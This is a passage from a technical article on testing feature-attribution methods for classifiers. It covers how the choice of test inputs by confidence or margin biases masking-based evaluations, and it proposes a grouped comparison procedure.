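| Online Shoppers | 56% | 0% | 5% |
| German Credit | 91% | 5% | 47% |
| MNIST | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83% | 77% | 74% |

GPEC was clearly more responsive on the tabular data, but on the images the noise estimates, which use no information about the boundary, fell about as much as GPEC's. On CIFAR-10, GPEC's average fell only from 0.029 to 0.028.

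Once trained, GPEC took 13 seconds for 100 MNIST images, while BayesSHAP took almost 12 hours. The 13 seconds don't include sampling the boundary, which happens during training. In another experiment, which separated the two sources of uncertainty, BayesSHAP had more estimation noise than another way of approximating Shapley values.

These experiments show that GPEC responds to a complicated boundary, as its kernel ensures, but not that attributions with high GPEC uncertainty are less faithful. A masking test on inputs grouped by GPEC uncertainty, with the margin held constant, would test whether they are.

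### How published tests choose their inputs

Many evaluations already select inputs by confidence, though not always deliberately. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) used classifiers that assign a "belief" to each class and a share to missing evidence, all summing to 1. They made heatmaps of the belief, the missing evidence, and the conflict between classes. They tested these heatmaps with MoRF and LeRF masking on up to 200 correctly classified images per class, choosing those with the highest belief.

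This rule favours inputs far from the boundary, which is a problem for the conflict maps. If the top class has a belief of 0.95, all its rivals together have at most 0.05, so there is hardly any conflict to locate. Only five of the MNIST test images showed any conflict. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the digits, but the selection rule probably contributed. Their clearest illustration of conflict is a photo of a cat with a belief of 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog". The model misclassifies the photo, so the rule would exclude it.

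Tests often include only inputs the model classifies correctly, as did the comparison of boundary attributions with hand-drawn boxes. This avoids having to choose which class to explain when the model is wrong. But it removes many inputs near the boundary and all the mistakes, which engineers often want to understand.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) reports its ImageNet results in separate groups named Correct, Cause and Repair. Judging by their names, the groups cover explaining a right answer, explaining the cause of a wrong one, and finding evidence that would restore the right one. Two of the tested methods restore image regions one at a time. Greedy search tries every remaining region and keeps the one that raises the model's score most, and PhaseWin approximates this search with less computation. The table shows both methods'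 results on ResNet-101.

| Group | Greedy: insertion | PhaseWin: insertion | Greedy: deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.841 | 0.804 | 0.130 |
| Cause | 0.739 | 0.680 | 0.048 |
| Repair | 0.548 | 0.467 | 0.017 |

Greedy search gets its worst insertion score and its best deletion score on the Repair group. This is probably because the model has little confidence in the target class for these images, which lowers the area under both curves regardless of the attribution. An average over the three groups would hide this pattern and would also depend on how many images each group contains.

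Greedy search's lead over PhaseWin on insertion also changes, from 0.036 on the Correct group to 0.081 on the Repair group. Testing only on correct predictions would make PhaseWin, which needs less compute, look like a better substitute for greedy search than it is.

### Comparing methods across confidence groups

A fair comparison needs to separate the quality of the attributions from the effects of the inputs' position. One way to do this is:

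1. Before computing any attributions, record each input's margin, confidence, predicted class and whether the prediction is correct. For a subsample, also measure the distance to a flip with more than one attack, and keep inputs that no attack can flip as a separate group.
2. Score correct and misclassified inputs separately. Within each set, form groups by margin, with the same mix of predicted classes in every group.
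3. If the attribution method involves randomness, run it at least five times per input and report how much the rankings vary in each group.
4. Mask every input in MoRF order, in LeRF order, and in about ten random orders that use regions of the same size and shape. Record the margin, the confidence and any flip after each step.
5. Rescale each input's margin curves, subtract the average random-order score for that input, and average the differences within each group.
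6. Compare the methods on the same inputs. Estimate the error by resampling whole inputs.
7. Repeat the test with a second replacement value.

Parts of this procedure come from published studies, though none of them carried out all of it. Samek and colleagues used a random-order control with ten repeats, Wang and colleagues combined several attacks, and Gu and colleagues reported their groups separately. The five runs follow Hwang and colleagues. They also warn that ten pairs drawn from five runs aren't independent observations, so step 6 resamples inputs. Grouping by margin, matching the classes, keeping unflippable inputs and running a control in every group are inferences from the problems described above.

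Matching the classes matters because rare classes tend to have smaller margins, as Akhavan Attar and colleagues note. Without matching, a comparison of near and far inputs could become a comparison of rare and common classes. Matching may be impossible on a dataset like Give Me Some Credit if the model is almost never certain that a borrower will default, in which case it is better to report each class separately.

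Each group needs its own control because random masks flip more predictions where the margin is small. If the test counts flips, a control pooled over the whole test set would make attributions look too good near the boundary and too bad far from it. With separate controls, a random attribution should score zero on average in every group, though passing that check doesn't rule out distortion from the values that replace masked features.

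Subtracting the control corrects for chance but not for the curvature of softmax. In the two-input logistic example, the perfect ranking beats the average random order by 0.10 at the far input and 0.05 at the near one when scored on confidence, but by 0.14 at both when scored on rescaled logits. Rescaled margins are therefore safer for comparing groups, with confidence and flips reported alongside them.

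The most reliable result is a change in how the methods rank near the boundary and far from it. If IG beats Grad-CAM near the boundary but loses to it far away, on matched inputs and with both replacement values, the methods probably differ in where they work well. A drop in both methods' scores near the boundary is less informative, because the inputs there may simply contain weaker or more scattered evidence.
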